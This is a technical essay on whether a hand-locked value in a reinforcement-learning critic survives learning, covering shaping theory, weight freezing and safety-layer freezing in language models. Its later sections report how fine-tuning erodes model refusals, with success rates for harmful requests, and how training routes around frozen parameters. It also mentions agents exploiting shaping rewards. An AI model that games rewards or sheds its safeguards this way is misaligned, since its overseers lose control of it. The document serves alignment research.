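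Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared successive versions without having seen these measurements. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps was solid. Later versions differed more in their understanding of king safety, and sometimes gave up material for an attack. Freezing the evaluation of material at 16,000 steps would have preserved the crude version. It would also have been hard, because AlphaZero has no single weight for a queen. The piece values in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* summarise the behaviour of the whole network, and the way the network represents material changes during training.

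### Why the lock cost Samuel so little

Piece advantage was a good but imperfect substitute for winning. After 28 games, the program with adjustable coefficients still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner, a well-known defensive position. Piece advantage couldn't help it choose between moves that all kept the same lead. Samuel had met a similar problem in the version that stored positions, where every move seemed to lead to a win and the scores didn't favor the shortest route. He solved it there by shrinking the score slightly at each step back through the search, much as a discount factor does, and called this giving the program a sense of direction.

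A fixed value can also go out of date when the environment changes. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes versions of AlphaZero trained on chess with altered rules, and estimates piece values for each variant from 10,000 games of self-play. Under the normal rules, a queen was worth 9.5 pawns and a knight 3.05. When pawns could also move sideways, they became much more valuable, and the queen fell to 5.92 pawns and the knight to 1.8. Swapping a knight for two pawns therefore loses about one pawn's worth of value under the normal rules but gains slightly under the new ones. A program with its piece values fixed at the old figures would always reject that exchange, even though it could still identify a knight correctly.

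Samuel's program never faced a change like this, because the rules of checkers stayed the same. The meaning of the locked term couldn't shift either. The program stored the board as patterns of ones and zeros, with a fixed place for each square, and found the piece advantage by counting. The counting code never changed, so the frozen weight always multiplied the quantity Samuel had in mind, however much the 38 other terms changed. Nobody can write a routine that counts human flourishing, so in Byrnes's plan the frozen weight would have to take its input from a pattern of activity in a world model that is still learning.

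## A worked example: one locked weight in a small value function

In Samuel's program, the adjustable weights could offset some of the fixed weight on piece advantage. A critic with only two weights shows how this happens and how far it can go. The designer locks the weight on a concept c at 10. The other weight, w, belongs to a feature x and stays free. The agent meets two states. State A contains both c and x, and state B contains only x, so

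V(A) = 10 + w and V(B) = w

Every visit ends at once with reward 0, so both states are really worth 0.

### How one free weight offsets the lock

Since nothing follows either state, the TD error is 0 minus the current value, which is −(10 + w) in A and −w in B. The lock stops the update from lowering the weight on c, but x is also active in A, and its weight w is not locked. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first visit to A has an error of −10, which lowers w to −1. A's value falls from 10 to 9, as the unprotected moon's value did on its first visit. B's value also falls to −1, although B has never given a negative reward.

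A visit to B now has an error of +1 and pushes w back up a little. If A makes up a share p of all visits, the average change in w per visit is

α[p × −(10 + w) + (1 − p) × −w] = α(−10p − w)

This is zero when w = −10p, and w moves towards that point from either side. The values therefore settle at

V(A) = 10(1 − p) and V(B) = −10p

With equal visits (p = 0.5), A is worth 5 and B is worth −5. Each visit to A then lowers w by 0.5 and each visit to B raises it by 0.5, so w fluctuates around −5. At p = 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth −9, with the locked weight still at 10.

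Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that TD learning also converges for larger critics that compute value as a weighted sum, if the agent updates on states as often as it visits them. Locking a term doesn't change this, because the locked term affects the free weights in the same way as a change in the rewards would, as the algebra below shows.

The agent's own choices determine p. Since A scores higher than B, the agent goes to A more often, p rises, and both values fall. As p approaches 1, A's value approaches 0 and B's approaches −10. By then the agent rarely visits B, so B keeps a bad score that only visits could correct.

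A does keep its lead over B. Its value is exactly 10 higher whatever w is, so an agent that relies on this critic to choose between them will always pick A, even if B gave a real reward of 40. In that case, with equal visits, w would settle at 15, giving A a value of 25 and B a value of 15, when their true values are 0 and 40. The lock preserves A's lead here only because the critic has no free feature that sets A apart from B. That lead doesn't help A against other options. At p = 0.9, the agent would prefer a third state that the critic correctly values at 2 to A.

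### A free feature that appears only with the concept

Now add a feature y that is found only in A, with a free weight u:

V(A) = 10 + w + u and V(B) = w

The errors in B disappear only when w = 0, and those in A then disappear only when u = −10. Both states end up with a value of 0 for any p between 0 and 1, so the cancellation is complete and A is no longer valued above B.

A world model with millions of concepts will usually contain something like y. Thoughts of the moon tend to come with thoughts of the night sky or a pale disc, and learning can put the negative weight on one of these or spread it over all of them. If c is active without the concepts that usually accompany it, their negative weights no longer cancel its value. The thought then scores 10 again until the agent has had enough experience of the new setting to lower the weights of the other concepts active there.

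Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this effect deliberately to make agents explore. They trained several value networks side by side and added to each one a second network with fixed random weights. Training adjusted the sum of the two, so given enough capacity the trained network compensates for the fixed one wherever the agent has data. The fixed network matters where there is little or no data. In an environment without rewards, ordinary networks may learn to predict 0 everywhere, even for states the agent has never seen, whereas the fixed networks make some of those states look promising.

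A locked weight on human flourishing might have a similar effect. The agent would be drawn to unfamiliar situations that involve the concept, then lose interest as it learned that they bring no reward.

### Why a cap on each free weight fails

Byrnes's patch limits how strong competing values can become. A similar limit, which keeps every free weight between −1 and 1, prevents cancellation fairly well when only x and y have free weights. With equal visits, both weights stop at −1, which leaves A at 8 and B at −1.

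If ten free features replace x and y, and all ten accompany c in A, the first visit has an error of −10, so each of the ten weights changes by 0.1 × −10 = −1. Together these changes lower A's value by 10, to 0, after a single visit, although every weight is within its cap.

In general, n active features with weights capped at m can subtract up to nm. To keep a thought with 200 active free concepts at 8 or above, the cap could be no higher than 0.01. Useful steps such as charging a battery could then gain almost no value, but Byrnes's plan depends on their gaining it. Forbidding negative weights would also prevent the cancellation, but the critic could then never assign negative value to anything. Even a very tight cap works only if each feature's activity stays at 1, and the world model may learn to change the activities.

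Limiting the combined contribution of the free weights avoids the arithmetic problem. If they can subtract at most 2 from the value of any thought containing c, that value can't fall below 8. This limit applies to the total value rather than to single weights, so it is similar to the clamp described later, but milder.

### A free value for every state

Cancellation goes furthest when the critic keeps a table, with one free number for each state. Write Φ(s) for the locked offset, which is 10 in states that contain c and 0 elsewhere. Write U(s) for the learned remainder, which starts at 0. The critic's value is V(s) = Φ(s) + U(s), and the TD error for a step from state s to state s′ is

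δ = r + γ[Φ(s′) + U(s′)] − [Φ(s) + U(s)]

The update adds αδ to U(s). Since Φ(s) never changes, V(s) also changes by αδ. An ordinary critic with no lock, whose table is initialized to Φ, starts with the same values. Given the same experience, both critics compute the same first error and make the same first change, so their values remain equal, and the same is true at every later step. With a table, a locked offset is therefore no better than an initial value. In the moon example, the remainder goes 0, −1, −1.9 while the total goes 10, 9, 8.1, as it did without protection.

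This follows from a theorem about a different subject, reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to speed up learning. The designer gives each state a "potential" Φ(s), a rough guess at how good it is, and pays the agent for moving to states with higher potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. One receives F on top of the ordinary reward. The other receives no extra reward but starts with Φ already added to its values. Both use Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state and assumes that the agent will take the best action next. Writing Q for the value without the added potential, the errors are

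- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
- with initial values: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action available in s′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two errors identical. The proof is by induction. Neither table has changed at the start, and if both have changed by equal amounts so far, the next experience produces equal errors and changes them equally again. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to other TD methods.

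To apply the theorem to the lock, regroup the TD error of the locked critic:

δ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γU(s′) − U(s)

The expression in brackets is the shaped reward. The free remainder U therefore learns exactly as Wiewiora's shaped learner does, and the total Φ + U matches the learner that started from Φ. The convergence proof for weighted sums also still applies, because ordinary TD learning updates the free weights, only with altered rewards.

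Many agents also have an actor, a learned component that selects actions directly and learns from the critic's TD error. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) state the corresponding identity for these agents. If the critic holds V − Φ, the shaped TD error equals the ordinary one, so the actor gets the same training signal. The identity is exact only if the potential is 0 at the end of an episode, the agent handles time limits correctly and the training software doesn't rescale rewards.

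In their experiments the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, while the critic's input covers only a small window around the agent. Such a critic presumably can't learn the remainder exactly, for the same reason that x alone couldn't cancel c. Neural networks add further complications. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when guarantees about shaping still hold under common engineering practices, such as reusing stored experience and normalising rewards.

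### The best policy stays the same

Because of this equivalence, a locked offset, like shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best one collects the most discounted reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding F to the rewards preserves the best policy. It also proves that no other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to do so unless the designer knows more about the environment.

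With γ at 0.9 and a potential of 10 on c, an agent that steps into c from a state with potential 0 receives 0.9 × 10 = 9. When it steps out again, it receives −10. Discounted by one step, that is −9, so the round trip adds up to 0. An agent that stays in c longer receives 9 − 10 = −1 for each extra step. These penalties offset the heavier discounting of the later −10, so the total is still 0.

The proof takes a few lines, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets it out in lecture slides. Let V* be the value of a state under the best policy. It satisfies

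V*(s) = max E[r + γV*(s′)]

where the maximum is over actions and E is the average over possible outcomes. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

V*(s) − Φ(s) = max E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V*(s′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for an agent with shaped rewards, and its solution is V* − Φ. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the same action is best on both sides.

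In the locked critic, the free remainder therefore moves toward V* − Φ and the total moves toward V*, the value implied by the real rewards alone. If c brings no reward and leads to none, the remainder in c goes to −10. The guarantee that makes shaping attractive for faster learning works against a designer who wants a lasting preference. It also extends to agents with a world model, since *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to them.

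The remainder can stay at zero only if the offset already equals V*. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that when V* is the shaping potential, the expected shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. The learner then has no state values to correct. Learning therefore leaves a hand-set offset alone when the offset agrees with the reward function, in which case the lock is unnecessary.

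Revising the offset during training doesn't change the best policy either, provided the offset enters as a shaping reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds however wrong the potential is, and even if the potential changes over time.

The guarantee applies to the final result of learning, which an agent may take a long time to reach. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* itself as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from corner to opposite corner. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent quickly learned a good route. When they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

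The agent's behaviour during training can also be harmful. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid through a gap in a line of lava, where stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. Their potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 as the agent approached the goal. Because the potential of an ended episode is 0, an agent that stepped into lava halfway across received a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Stepping into lava was never the best choice over a whole episode, but a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. A locked offset could likewise do good or harm until the free values adjust to it.

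### Clamping the total value

A designer can prevent all this cancellation by clamping the total, so that the critic returns exactly 10 for any state containing c, whatever the free weights are. Consider a chain of three states, s1, s2 and c, with no rewards and γ at 0.9. Ordinary TD learning at the earlier states gives

V(s2) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

V(s1) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Now suppose the agent can collect a real reward of 5 at s2 by ending the episode there. It compares 5 with 9, goes on to c, and gets nothing. It would still take a real reward above 9 at s2. Learning never corrects the choice, because the error comes entirely from the value the designer has fixed. At k steps from c, that value is discounted to 10 × 0.9ᵏ, so the agent will pass up a reward of 5 from as far as six steps away, where the discounted value is 5.3. With γ at 0.99, it will do so from as far as 68 steps away.

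Mathematicians call a fixed value of this kind a boundary condition: the values elsewhere have to fit it, and it doesn't have to fit them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also has boundary conditions, but it sets them to 0, because no reward can follow the end of an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when a shaping potential breaks this rule. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

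γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

The agent can't change Φ(start), but its actions determine which final state it reaches. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. For any γ above about 0.1, shaping makes the agent prefer the state with no reward. Because the episode ends there, no later step subtracts the potential the agent received on arrival.

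Grześ recommends setting every final potential to 0 to avoid this mistake. A designer who clamps c makes the same mistake on purpose. R-max, a model-based algorithm that Grześ also discusses, makes it temporarily. It assumes that any action it has tried too few times leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible value. Planning carries that value back to earlier states, which draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried. Once the agent has tried an action enough times, R-max uses what it has learned about that action instead.

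Clamping requires some care with the free weights. Return to states A and B, and suppose the designer overrides the critic's output in A but leaves the update rule as it was. Every visit to A now has an error of −10, and since the output can't change, the error never shrinks. It goes on pushing w down, and only visits to B push it back up. The two balance when 10p = −(1 − p)w, which gives

w = −10p / (1 − p)

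When A and B are visited equally often, B's value is −10, and at p = 0.9 it is −90. The designer therefore also has to gate the free weights so that visits to A don't change them. Software that derives updates from the gradient of the clamped output does this automatically, because a constant has a gradient of zero. With the gate in place, w depends only on visits to B and settles at 0.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by keeping separate sets of weights. The agent learns an ordinary critic for its main task and also practises subtasks. In each subtask, it tries to reach a state where a chosen feature is strong while collecting as much reward as possible on the way. It scores the state where the subtask stops using the ordinary critic's weighted sum, but with the chosen feature's weight replaced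 by a fixed, higher "bonus weight". The agent never updates the ordinary weights from that inflated score, so they don't shift to offset it. It does use the score to train a second set of weights, used only for the subtask, and so the states on the way acquire value.

The experiment tested bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The chosen feature marked the hallway, and the shortest path to it crossed an area with a reward of -1 per step. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent learned to go around this area, and with 100 it went straight through. A weight of 10 gave intermediate behaviour. These policies were only for the subtask. The agent used them as options when planning for its main task, where it still compared plans by their ordinary rewards.

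### What the actor learns

In the chain, the agent is drawn to c. If c doesn't end the episode, an actor will also learn to stay there. Suppose the agent can either stay in c or leave for a state worth 0, with no reward for either. The TD errors are

- staying: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1
- leaving: 0 + 0 − 10 = −10

Both are negative, so whichever action the agent takes, the update makes that action less likely. But leaving gets ten times the correction. Sutton and colleagues write out a standard update for the actor, which gives each action a numerical preference and converts the preferences into probabilities. If q is the present probability of staying, the average change in the preference for staying is proportional to

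q(1 − q) × (−1) + (1 − q)q × 10 = 9q(1 − q)

The first term comes from steps on which the agent stays. The second comes from steps on which it leaves, since making leaving less likely makes staying more likely. The result is positive unless q is 0 or 1, so the probability of staying rises towards 1. Leaving for s2 and coming straight back is no better, because that error is 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. Leaving would be worthwhile only for a real reward of more than 9.

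If only the weight is locked and the table value for c can still change, this attraction fades. Once the remainder in c reaches −10 and the states around it are also worth 0, staying and leaving both have an error of 0, so the errors don't push the actor toward either.

### Paying a reward for the concept

The error of −1 for staying in the clamped state never goes away, and it measures how far the clamp departs from the real rewards. If staying in c gave a reward of 1 per step, the true value of staying there forever would be 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The designer could change the reward function to give that reward. Staying would then have an error of 0 and leaving would still have an error of −10, so the actor would learn the same behaviour, but the critic's value for c would now be consistent with the rewards.

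This case needs no lock, because learning keeps the value at 10. If V(c) falls to 6, staying has an error of 1 + 5.4 − 6 = +0.4, which raises it again, and at 14 the error is −0.4, which lowers it. However, the reward determines only the total value of a state, not the weight on c. In state A, a reward of 10 would make the weights of c and y add up to 10, and if both started at 0, they would end at 5 each.

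The drawback is that the reward function has to detect c, and the agent may find other ways to trigger the detector, which is the kind of loophole Byrnes wanted to avoid. Rewarding progress towards c instead of c itself creates a loophole that is especially easy to exploit. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

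Khabibullaev and Dandekar reproduced the problem by rewarding agents whenever their potential rose without penalizing them when it fell. An agent could get a discounted total reward of about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, which is of the same order as the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task.

Penalizing the agent for moving away closes this loophole, but it also makes the bonus potential-based, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. To keep the agent choosing c when the reward function favors something else, a designer has to change which policy is best, and then no general theorem rules out unwanted side effects.

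### When each kind of lock holds

The table gives the values that A and B settle at when A makes up 90% of visits.

| What the designer does | V(A) | V(B) | Lasting effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 10 on c and locks nothing | 0 | 0 | None |
| Locks the weight on c, with x free | 1 | −9 | A always beats B, but loses to anything the critic values above 1 |
| Locks the weight on c, with x and y free | 0 | 0 | None where the agent has enough experience |
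| Clamps A at 10, but lets visits to A change w | 10 | −90 | A beats anything valued below 10, and the agent shuns B for no reason |
| Clamps A at 10 and blocks those changes | 10 | 0 | A beats anything valued below 10 |
| Pays a reward of 10 in A, with all weights free | 10 | 0 | The same, and learning restores the value if something disturbs it |

A locked weight therefore has a lasting effect only to the extent that the free features can't reproduce the pattern of where c occurs. The single free feature in the two-state example can't reproduce most of that pattern, but a table with a free value for each state can reproduce all of it. Neural networks have no such table, but they have many free parameters, and a designer can't tell from the algebra alone how much of a frozen part's effect they will cancel.

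## Neural networks trained further with some parameters frozen or held back

Only experiments can show how much of a frozen part's effect the rest of a large neural network will cancel. Researchers have run many such experiments for other purposes, such as keeping a network from losing an old skill or keeping a language model from answering harmful requests after further training. None of the experiments described here involved freezing a value set by hand, so they apply to that case only by analogy.

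### Elastic weight consolidation

A neural network that learns one task and then another tends to lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a soft lock against it called elastic weight consolidation. The method records the value θᵢ* of every parameter at the end of the old task. While the network learns the new task, it minimises

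L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task. The second term pulls each parameter back towards its old value, like a spring. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and Fᵢ sets the stiffness of the spring on parameter i.

F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in a parameter affects the network's outputs on the old task's data. To estimate it, the programmer takes the gradient of the log-probability of those outputs, squares it and averages over examples. Near a minimum, F equals the curvature of the old task's error, so changing a parameter with a high F would quickly increase that error. Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep one number per parameter, which saves computation and memory but ignores how parameters interact.

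They expected the method to work because a large network has many parameter settings that perform equally well, so a good setting for the new task probably lies close to the old one. Having many equally good settings also makes it easier for free parameters to cancel the effect of a locked one.

Their Atari experiment is the most relevant here, because the network was a value function that estimated the future score from each action. A single network played ten games in turn, with human-level play counting as 1 point per game. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, since the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With the springs it learned several, though ten separate networks would have scored higher. It also used other aids, including a few parameters reserved for each game and a module that recognised which game was being played.

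Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested whether F identifies the important parameters by adding noise to a network trained on one game. Noise aimed mainly at parameters with low F did less harm than noise spread evenly, as they had hoped. But noise restricted to changes that, according to F, should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise aimed at parameters with low F. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which parameters don't matter. A designer who relied on F would therefore protect some important parameters too weakly.

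Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) supported the basic result in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that the method greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. They tested it only on image classification, so they didn't retest the value function. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) described the method as promising but its theory and wider applicability as unresolved.

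### A hand-set value on a spring

Suppose the designer writes 10 onto the moon's weight, w, and attaches a spring to it. The data favour 0, with an error of (h/2)w², where h is the curvature. Learning then minimises

(h/2)w² + (λF/2)(w − 10)²

The slope is zero when hw + λF(w − 10) = 0, which gives

w = 10λF / (h + λF)

If the spring and the data are equally stiff, the value settles at 5. A spring four times as stiff holds it at 8, and one 99 times as stiff holds it at 9.9. A spring pulls harder as the value falls, so it stops the decline permanently, whereas a gate that opens less often only slows it. The value still always settles somewhat below the one the designer chose.

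How far below 10 the value settles depends partly on the agent's behaviour. In a linear critic with squared error, F is the average of x² over the data from before the edit, and h is the same average over the data since. Suppose λ is 1 and the moon was fully active in 1% of the agent's thoughts before the edit. If that share stays the same, h equals F and the value settles at 5. But an agent that has just come to value the moon highly will think about it more. If the share rises to 10%, the value settles at 10 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.9.

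F also doesn't depend on the weight the designer set. A weight of 10 and a weight of 0 get the same spring if their concepts were equally active in the old data. Because F measures importance for past data, a concept that seldom came up gets a weak spring however much the designer cares about it. The designer therefore has to set the stiffness by hand as well as the value. In a larger network, the designer could replace F with a measure of how strongly each parameter affects the critic's score for thoughts that contain the concept.

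Stiff springs on one weight don't prevent the other weights from offsetting it. Hold the moon at exactly 10, and let n other concepts always accompany it. Their weights start at 0, each with a spring k times as stiff as the pull of the data. The total then settles at

10k / (n + k)

With k = 1, one companion lowers the total to 5 and ten companions lower it to 0.9, though none of the ten moves by more than 1. Like a cap on each free weight, springs fail here because many small changes add up.

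### Learning rates that depend on agreement

Beal and Smith, whose chess program learned what the pieces are worth, devised a gate for TD learning that they called temporal coherence. Its purpose was to make learning both fast and stable. As *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* explains, each weight has its own learning rate:

αᵢ = |Nᵢ| / Aᵢ

N is the sum of all the changes that TD learning has recommended for the weight, and A is the sum of their absolute values. The program adds up the changes before scaling them by the weight's learning rate, so a rate that has dropped to 0 can rise again. Each weight's rate starts at 1 and multiplies an overall learning rate.

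Temporal coherence treats changes in a consistent direction as a sign that a weight still needs adjusting, and changes that cancel out as mostly noise. In a simple test, the program estimated the chance that a random walk would end at one side. A fixed learning rate of 0.1 brought the estimates close to the true values in about 50 walks, but they kept fluctuating. A rate of 0.01 gave steadier estimates but took about 500 walks. Temporal coherence learned faster and settled on more stable values than fixed rates, both in this test and in chess.

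The gate protects a weight well when the weight agrees with experience. If its recommended changes are +2, −2, +1 and −1, then N is 0, A is 6 and the rate is 0. But the recommended changes for the moon all have the same sign (−10, −9, −8.1 and so on), so N and A are equal in size and the rate stays at 1. With an overall rate of 0.1, the moon's value falls to 4.8 after seven visits, as it did with no gate.

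A long history before the edit would delay the loss a little. Suppose the earlier changes totalled 100 in absolute size but summed to zero. The first visit after the edit then has a rate of 0 and leaves the value unchanged, but it and every later visit add to N. After ten visits the rate has risen to 0.48 and the value has dropped to about 7.5. The gate opens when updates keep pushing the value in one direction, as they do when the reward function disagrees with a hand-set value.

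### Freezing what makes a language model refuse

The largest tests of hard freezes have been in language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and they or their customers often fine-tune the models afterwards, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the dataset is harmless. The designer of a hand-set value faces a similar problem, since in both cases the later training does nothing in particular to preserve what someone put in.

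The loss of safety seems to come from what the model learns rather than from further training itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuning on harmless human-written answers with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage, and with one dataset it made the model slightly safer at first. *DataShield* (2026) examined the internal activity of models before and after harmless fine-tuning. The models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but their tendency to comply had increased. The analogous change in a critic would be for the concept to survive while its value changed, which locking the value is supposed to prevent.

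Several freezing methods have worked in the tests their developers ran. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a small group of adjacent layers in the middle of the network as crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. The method built on this finding freezes those layers and trains the rest. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes individual parameters instead, and reports that safety declined by no more than 1% after 1,000 iterations of fine-tuning on various tasks.

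*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples designed to shift its identity, with different numbers of its bottom layers frozen. Harmful requests then got past the model's refusals 99.80% of the time with nothing frozen, 79.61% with three layers frozen and 1.15% with six. Every later layer works on the output of the bottom ones, so freezing them may have helped by keeping the model's representation of a request steady. In the critic, the equivalent would be protecting xᵢ as well as wᵢ.

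Other results are much less encouraging. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) froze different fractions of the neurons most important for safety while fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Freezing preserved safety only when the model trained on ten examples and more than half of these neurons were frozen. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways that bypass the frozen neurons. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing layers can help when a few harmful examples enter the data by accident, but that under heavier pressure the change moves to the unfrozen layers.

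Reviews of this work also disagree about how well freezing preserves safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing as effective at maintaining baseline safety, though it makes the model somewhat less adaptable. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) both cite evidence that freezing the parameters linked to safety isn't enough by itself.

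The results probably differ partly because training pushes against the protected behavior more strongly in some cases than in others, and partly because the methods freeze different amounts of the network. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals as a side effect, since nothing in the data rewards the model for answering harmful requests, and it ends after a limited number of steps. A reward function that conflicts with a hand-set value produces an error on every visit for as long as the agent learns. A lock that preserves refusals through 1,000 iterations of harmless fine-tuning hasn't been tested against such repeated errors. The encouraging results are therefore better evidence about a hand-set value that later rewards mostly don't affect than about one they contradict.

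### Finding the parameters to freeze

A freeze also depends on finding the right parameters. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four search methods, which identify single parameters, neurons, whole layers, or parts of a small set of added weights. They ran each method with ten sets of harmful prompts to see whether it would find the same region every time.

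For three of the methods, the researchers divided the number of parameters or neurons selected on all ten datasets by the number selected on at least one. A perfectly consistent method would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. When they removed the parts that the model also needs for ordinary questions, no score was above 0.37. The test is strict, because a parameter is excluded if it isn't selected on even one of the datasets. With the layer method, they found consistent layers in the first stage but couldn't reproduce the second, which is meant to determine the exact boundaries.

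A search can look more reliable than it is when most of its datasets are similar. Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time and measured how much the last one reduced the overlap. Nine of the datasets came from the same source. When one of these nine came last, it reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, as if the region had nearly settled. When the dataset from a different source came last, it reduced the overlap by 23.7%. A designer who located "human flourishing" with one collection of videos, then confirmed the result with more videos of the same kind, could be falsely reassured in the same way.

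Li and colleagues note that their results concern consistency and don't refute the successes of particular methods. Two different sets of frozen parameters might both work. But the overlap with ordinary abilities suggests a drawback, since freezing a parameter that serves both purposes also stops it from learning anything else. Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tries to reduce this conflict by separating safety neurons from the "foundation neurons" that support the model's general abilities. Gradient routing, covered in the next section, avoids the search for parameters to freeze by controlling which parameters each training example may change.

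The location also varies with the network's design. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* scores each parameter by how much the model's safety responds to a change in it, scaled by how widely such parameters vary. This score is close to what should replace F when protecting a hand-set value, because it measures a parameter's importance to what is being protected rather than to past tasks in general. In standard models, the highest-scoring parameters are mostly in the attention layers in the middle of the network. In models that send each input through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, they are mostly in the experts of the late layers.

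The separate critic in Byrnes's plan would narrow the search to the weights that lead into it, but the designer would still have to identify the concept in the world model.

### When other parts of the network take over

Li and colleagues raise the possibility of "functional compensation", in which neurons outside a frozen region come to do a similar job to those inside it. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that uses this flexibility deliberately. The method finds the neurons most responsible for a model's refusals, freezes them, and gradually switches them off while training the rest of the model to behave safely. The rest of the model learns to refuse without them. The method then switches the original neurons back on, so that refusals depend less on any one group.

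A designer could try something similar with a hand-set value by training several parts of the critic to give the concept a high score, so that damage to one part would do less harm. These copies wouldn't protect the value from the reward function, though. Training on an error in the total score adjusts every copy that can still learn, and free parameters can offset frozen copies just as they can offset a single frozen weight.

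The experiments on language models also rightly test behaviour. A frozen parameter stays the same during fine-tuning by design, so researchers check how the model responds to harmful requests. The equivalent for a hand-set value would be to check the scores and rank of whole thoughts that contain the concept, in many different settings, as well as the weight.

### Slow and frozen value functions

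Some work on reinforcement learning divides the critic itself into a slow part and a fast part. A lecture in McGill University's *More on Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* describes a value function of the form

V(s) = V_permanent(s) + V_transient(s)

A critic can be split into a permanent part, which learns value estimates useful across many tasks, and a transient part, which quickly learns corrections for the current one. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal in each corner, and the rewards for the goals changed every 50 episodes. The two-part critic adapted quickly to each change and retained more about the other tasks than an ordinary TD critic did.

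A designer could write a hand-set value into the permanent part and freeze it, but the transient part would then learn a correction of −10 for the moon, just as the free remainder does in a table. The division does give the designer the new option of clearing the transient part from time to time. The moon's value would return to 10 at once, and the designer wouldn't have to find the concept again, provided the representation feeding the permanent part hadn't changed. However, the agent would lose its recent corrections for everything else, and the moon's value would start falling again on the next visit.

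The same lecture describes a problem that affects any frozen weight in a network that keeps learning. After many tasks, ordinary networks become worse at learning new ones, partly because many of their units go dormant and are almost never active. If the unit that represents the moon goes dormant, its frozen weight of 10 is multiplied by an activity of about 0 and contributes almost nothing. One remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the units so that they can learn again. A designer who used it would have to exempt the moon's unit. Otherwise the unit could be reset and learn to represent something else while keeping the frozen weight.

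Freezing an entire value model, including its internal representations, protects it most fully from later changes. Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, a 2025 method for training language models, first trains a value model and then keeps it fixed while the language model learns from its scores. If a designer had edited such a value model to value some concept highly, the edit would last, because no weight in the model could change to cancel it and the model's representations of situations would also stay fixed.

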